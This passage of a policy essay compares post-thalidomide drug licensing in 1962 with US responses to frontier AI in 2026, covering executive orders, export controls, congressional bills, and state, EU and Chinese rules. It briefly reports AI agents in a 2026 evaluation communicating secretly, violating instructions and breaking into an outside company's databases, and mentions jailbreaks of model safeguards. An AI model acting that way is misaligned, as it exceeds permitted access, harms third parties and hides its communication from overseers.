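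The malformations were also visible to parents and doctors, whatever Grünenthal disclosed. Outsiders may hear about an AI incident only if the company reports it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, and it has not said whether it told the European Union's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The article attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report. Unreported incidents cannot create the public pressure that crisis-driven licensing depends on.

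A law could instead be based on the harm a model might do. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a hostile opinion piece, says that a draft bill from Anthropic would have regulators block a model's release if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. The official count of 17 American births would fall below the 50-person threshold. But at Canada's rate, a full American launch would have affected at least 1,000 babies, and a regulator who predicted that would have blocked the drug. Such a threshold is useful only if officials can forecast harm, and in 1960 nobody had run the animal tests that would have made a forecast possible.

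### A file already on a reviewer's desk

Kelsey was able to hold thalidomide back under existing law. The 1938 Act already required Merrell to send the FDA its data and wait, so an official was in a position to ask questions when doubts arose about the drug. AI Now Institute found in 2024 that AI companies faced no comparable requirement before entering the market. The executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary testing program, though Just Security points out that a binding system would also need the order's planned benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities. Without required submissions, officials may not learn of a near miss until after it has passed.

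A reviewer with a file and the power to refuse a model's release would still be too late if the model did damage before then. Breakthrough Journal recounts how AI agents in the Hugging Face case of 2026 communicated secretly, violated their instructions and broke into outside databases. This happened during an evaluation, so a license covering only public release would not have applied.

The FDA's investigational drug rules, which govern testing rather than sale, were the remedy for the failure behind the American births linked to Merrell's experimental tablets. That failure is a close parallel to the harm AI systems can cause during testing, so for such systems these rules are a better precedent than the approval requirement.

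AI licensing controls would still have to start earlier than drug controls do. A company can make a new molecule in its laboratory without asking the FDA, because it is unlikely to harm anyone outside until someone takes it. *Certified Safe* proposes a stricter rule than Congress imposed on drug makers after thalidomide. A company would need permission before it began to train a large model, partly to guard against theft and unapproved internal use.

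## AI incidents and the government response in 2026

Washington faced a series of AI alarms in 2026, which makes the year a test of the claim that legislatures adopt strong licensing only after a disaster or near miss. By December 4, Congress had several strong bills before it but had not passed any. The Trump administration had gone further than Congress, though it denied that it was licensing anything. It took its strongest step in June, a month before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software.

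### The Mythos alarm and a canceled signing

In April, Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, had made a breakthrough in cybersecurity. A model that finds software weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers, and officials worried about its misuse. On May 6, Hassett said he wanted such models released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

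The White House's draft order was much milder. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked text under which companies could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. One clause barred reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The only binding provision required the Attorney General to enforce the law against people who used AI to break into computers. The Next Web later described the 90-day testing as mandatory, but the leaked text is better evidence.

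The White House invited AI executives to a signing on May 21. Görgen cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks each spoke to Trump the night before or that morning. Trump then called off the ceremony, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. Sacks had worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

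Görgen thinks the comparison with the FDA was wrong, because the draft gave the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would have kept its results classified. The FDA is a civilian agency that has to ask for public comment on its rules and defend its decisions in court. The Commerce Department did have a civilian testing group, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had carried out about 40 evaluations of models before release. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it deleted the details from its website within days.

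### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, without a ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the version from May. The most visible change was a shorter review, 30 days instead of 90. The full text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

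1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
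4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The developer can decline at every step. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

On paper, the 2026 order was weaker than the notification system of 1938. Merrell had to file its thalidomide data and then wait 60 days, and the FDA could refuse the application. The 2026 order did not require AI developers to file anything and gave officials no power to refuse a release. Its 30-day period, unlike the 60-day wait, ended when the first outside partners received the model, which could be well before the public did.

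The test also covered only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists other gaps. The order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on money agencies already had. The review could miss a danger if a major developer stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short.

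### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after the signing, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern.

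Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around a model's safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department about such "jailbreaks". On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure.

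The department lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export the models, and that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). He was less careful about the word "approve" in public, where he said his staff had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

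OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, for June 26. At the government's request, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and complained about the government picking the customers. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

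### The argument that this was licensing

Several commentators concluded that the United States now had de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the restricted GPT-5.6 launch, repeats a prediction made when Trump signed the order, that the order's voluntary program was really involuntary. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but the request to OpenAI convinced him that the policy covered the industry.

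The Center for American Progress sets out the argument most fully. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that after the government shut down one company's best models, its request to OpenAI, which complied, carried an obvious threat. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, which may be a reason to discount its fear that he would use the system to punish enemies. Its interpretation of the events is harder to dismiss because people who disagree with it about most other things share it.

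Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, told the Financial Times on July 3 that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said a central agency would hinder AI progress. The report that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 came five days later.

GPT-5.6 is better evidence for de facto licensing than Fable 5. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the government acted, so the controls worked more like the emergency power that Congress gave the health secretary in 1962 to suspend a drug already on sale. OpenAI held back a general release until officials agreed to it, as a company would under a licensing system. Still, this is one model from one company. A company with less to lose might have refused the request, and nobody knows what the government would have done.

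The government's legal position was also weak. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute authorizing them, and that courts would have stopped an attempt. Export law governs only what foreigners may receive. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic shut the model off for everyone.

Britain's voluntary drug committee also had no legal authority, but its arrangement with the industry was public. The American agencies finished their "voluntary framework" in early August but had still not published it on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Axios' *AI+ Government* had called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". An AI company that officials turned down would have had no published standard to meet.

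These events only partly fit the crisis claim. Alarm about a model's abilities and weak safeguards did lead to something like licensing within three months. But there were no victims to show the public, and the executive branch imposed the controls without a vote in Congress.

### Hugging Face and the July bills

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face. The agent had started out in an internal test of how well the models, including an unreleased one, could exploit software weaknesses. This was an actual break-in at another company, so it was closer to a focusing event than Mythos had been.

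Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers of the largest systems would have to keep the ability to shut them down and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

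The bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers probe a model for dangerous behavior. The Hugging Face agent came out of a test and ran on an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue about whether an attack on another company still counts as part of the test, but the bill seems designed for a different kind of accident.

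The bill's coverage has a second gap. It covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model released last month has no revenue from the previous year. If "system" means a single model and not a product line such as ChatGPT, the bill would miss new models in the months when people know least about them. The 1962 amendments, by contrast, closed the sixty-day loophole that thalidomide had exposed.

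The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), was mainly about disclosure. It would require a public registry of developers, a report on each new frontier model at release, and reports of critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally, so the bill came closer to covering the Hugging Face case than Lieu's did.

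As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Obernolte and Trahan had developed it from a June draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state rules for three years.

### September pressure and a voluntary accord

Pressure for a stronger law grew in September. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress was asleep at the wheel. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he pointed to researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and to an earlier failure to regulate social media. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter (ARI, 2026) that cited the summer's incidents as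 the reason for binding standards and asked Congress to require the government to set them.

Senators were already negotiating a similar bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. They had not settled who would test the models or how much power the government would have.

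Bipartisan talks on a power to block releases would have been surprising a year earlier, but they had not produced a published text. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House by September 17.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord has no legal force. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Trump called it "morally binding", and Schiff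 answered that there was "too much profit motive" for companies to police themselves.

By early December, the White House's SI Force, a group that works on advanced AI, had told frontier developers to keep one of their promises, hiring outside safety auditors, by December 31. This looks like another voluntary commitment that became firmer after companies agreed to it, but auditors do not decide whether a model goes on sale.

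### The election and the December bills

On November 3 Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The question asked about AI and data centers together, and a voter worried about a data center's effect on their electricity bill may have no opinion on licensing. Politicians still treated the result as an instruction to act on AI.

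The outgoing Congress had until January 3, 2027, to pass bills. Lieu wanted it to pass the Kill Switch Act, which was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte and other House Republicans hoped to pass his summer bill before the Democrats took over. The bill would write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. West Germany's 1961 drug act shows the risk in this, since few legislators want to reopen a weak law they have just passed.

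Democrats meanwhile strengthened their own bills. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would override only the weaker state laws. Narrowing the override lost the bill its Republican sponsor, Obernolte, who did not sign on to the outline. Overriding state laws had come to divide people who otherwise agreed, as compulsory patent licensing had for Kefauver. Dropping the licensing provision in 1962 won the support of the industry's allies.

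Two more proposals followed within weeks. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline that became the draft SAFE AI Act. Schiff's MONITOR Act came at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

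| Proposal | Sponsors | Control over release | Status by December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | None before release; shutdown orders after an incident | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Regulator can block a dangerous model, but no binding safety standards | Revised without its Republican co-author |
| Senate draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Government can block an unsafe model | No text published when reported in September |
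| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal | Approval required for high-risk systems | Framework, not introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government tests models against its own standards and can block them | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Approval required for advanced models | Introduced |

A power to block a release is weaker than licensing because the model is still released if the regulator does nothing, as a drug was under the 1938 law. By that measure, only the MONITOR Act and the charter plan are clearly licensing proposals. The SAFE AI Act comes close, and its final text would have to specify what happens when the government's tests run late.

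Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released her charter plan on October 1, and it goes well beyond anything in drug law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and put a union representative on their boards. They could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear how many businesses it would cover. Kefauver's bill also began with a broad attack on an industry's structure, and the Senate kept the parts about testing.

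The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, which would cover a case like Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three bills, but they object that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If a generation of models lasts 10 to 15 months, at least one whole generation would pass before those measures took effect. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately.

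Anthropic had its own ideas. It had already circulated the draft bill under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further outline, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarizes:

- Companies would assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
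- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would have access much like an employee's.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Safety experts replied that the plan would not stop the most dangerous developments. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI outright. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to like the outline, because a law would make its rivals do much of what Anthropic said it was already doing.

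None of these proposals had become law. In *United States*, a summary from late November, the lawyer Tam describes federal policy as mostly voluntary, and neither chamber seems to have passed a frontier AI safety bill by December 4. The angry hearings Congress held that week were about Nvidia and the sale of AI chips to China. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus meant to respond quickly to incidents. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wanted a select committee on AI. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

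### The six conditions in 1962 and 2026

Six conditions seem to have helped turn a near miss into licensing under the 1962 law. The entries for 2026 are judgments, and a reader could reasonably disagree with one or two of them.

| Condition | 1962 | 2026, to December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A drafted bill | Present. S. 1552 had been in the Senate for 15 months | Partial. No licensing bill was ready in April or July; several strong texts existed by December |
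| An agency able to administer it | Present. The FDA had reviewed new drugs for 24 years | Partial. CAISI had run about 40 evaluations but could not refuse a release, and the NSA had taken over part of the work |
| Identifiable victims | Present. Children with visible injuries | Weak. Mostly companies whose systems agents had entered |
| A clear cause | Present. Two doctors had traced the injuries to one drug | Partial. OpenAI named its own agent, but people disagreed about whether to blame the model or the test |
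| Press attention | Present from July 15 | Present for much of the year |
| Presidential support | Present. Kennedy asked for a stronger bill | Absent for legislation, though the administration restricted models itself |
| Result | A licensing law 87 days after the first big story | No law 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure |

The last row makes Congress in 2026 look slower than it was. Kefauver had been at work for almost three years when Kennedy signed the law, whereas Congress had been at work on AI for six months if we count from the June draft of the Great American AI Act. The same comparison for West Germany would have shown no licensing law after 136 days, and still none after 14 years.

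The lack of a ready bill probably explains much of the delay. In July 1962, senators who wanted to act already had a bill that required proof of efficacy. The most developed bill in July 2026 was about transparency and the rights of the states, so members who wanted to stop dangerous models had to draft a new one. That changed during the year, and Congress will have several bills to work from when the next alarm comes.

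The president's opposition may prove harder to overcome. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoes a bill, an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Eleven Republican senators would have to join every Democrat, as would 31 Republican representatives if the House majority stays at 259. Kennedy's signature on the 1962 amendments was never in doubt in this way. Cruz says he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

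The effect of having no victims is less clear. Voters told pollsters that they cared about AI, and both parties produced bills, without any equivalent of the photographs that Helen Taussig showed the FDA. So a legislature can start work on a law without injured people to point to. It is not yet clear whether it can pass one, because the 2026 bills have not faced a vote in which a senator would have to explain a "no" to frightened parents.

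### AI laws without a comparable disaster

Other countries and several American states regulated advanced AI before these events, so politicians do not always ignore AI until it hurts people. But most of these laws do not require licenses, so they are not evidence against the narrower claim that AI licensing waits for a disaster.

**The European Union.** The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law took effect in stages from August 2024. No AI disaster came first. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised legislation in 2019, and the Act borrowed from European rules on the safety of products such as toys and machinery. The Dutch government fell in January 2021 after the tax authority, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The scandal strengthened the case for the Act, but the plan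 was already under way. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU scrambled in 2023 to add rules for generative models. A new product thus changed the law's contents, much as the Elixir had in 1938.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models mainly require disclosure, with added duties to manage risk. The developer of a very capable model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but may release it without waiting for an answer. The Commission can later restrict or recall the model. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are closer to an audit. The maker must show before sale that the system meets the requirements, but in most cases it checks this itself, and an independent body must examine only some systems. The EU licenses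 medicines but chose not to license AI models, even though it was acting early and was free to require licences.

**American states.** American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The details differ:

| State | Main duty | Type | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Disclosure | January 2026 |
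| New York | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Disclosure | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Adds a yearly independent check on compliance | Disclosure and audit | Audits from 2028 |
| Connecticut | Internal channels for reporting risks, and protection for whistleblowers | Internal reporting | Adopted |

California and New York are the clearest counterexamples, because their governors signed the laws in September and December 2025, months before Mythos. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the legislature then passed a milder one that major developers could accept. Fear of future harm was enough to pass these laws, though neither state gave officials the power to keep a model off the market.

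Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts how the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote left states free to try rules that Congress had not managed to write itself. The 2026 bills show the influence of those state rules, since nearly all of them include frameworks, incident reports and outside audits.

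China is the hardest case for the claim that AI licensing waits for a crisis. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. A company whose service could influence public opinion had to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies test their models against long lists of questions, submit the results and wait for officials to clear them before opening the service to the public. Baidu and a few others received the first clearances at the end of August 2023. This is in effect a licensing system, and it has lasted much longer than the American controls of June 2026.

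No accident preceded China's measures. China already had filing rules for recommendation algorithms and separate rules for synthetic images and video, and officials had just seen that ChatGPT could discuss any subject with anyone. They worried mainly about what a model might say about politics. An agency wrote the measures, so they do not directly contradict a claim about legislatures, and officials who already control what people may publish need to change less to regulate AI than the U.S. Congress does. China's review tests for forbidden content far more than for the cyber abilities that alarmed Washington, so a model could pass it and still be dangerous in the way Mythos was.
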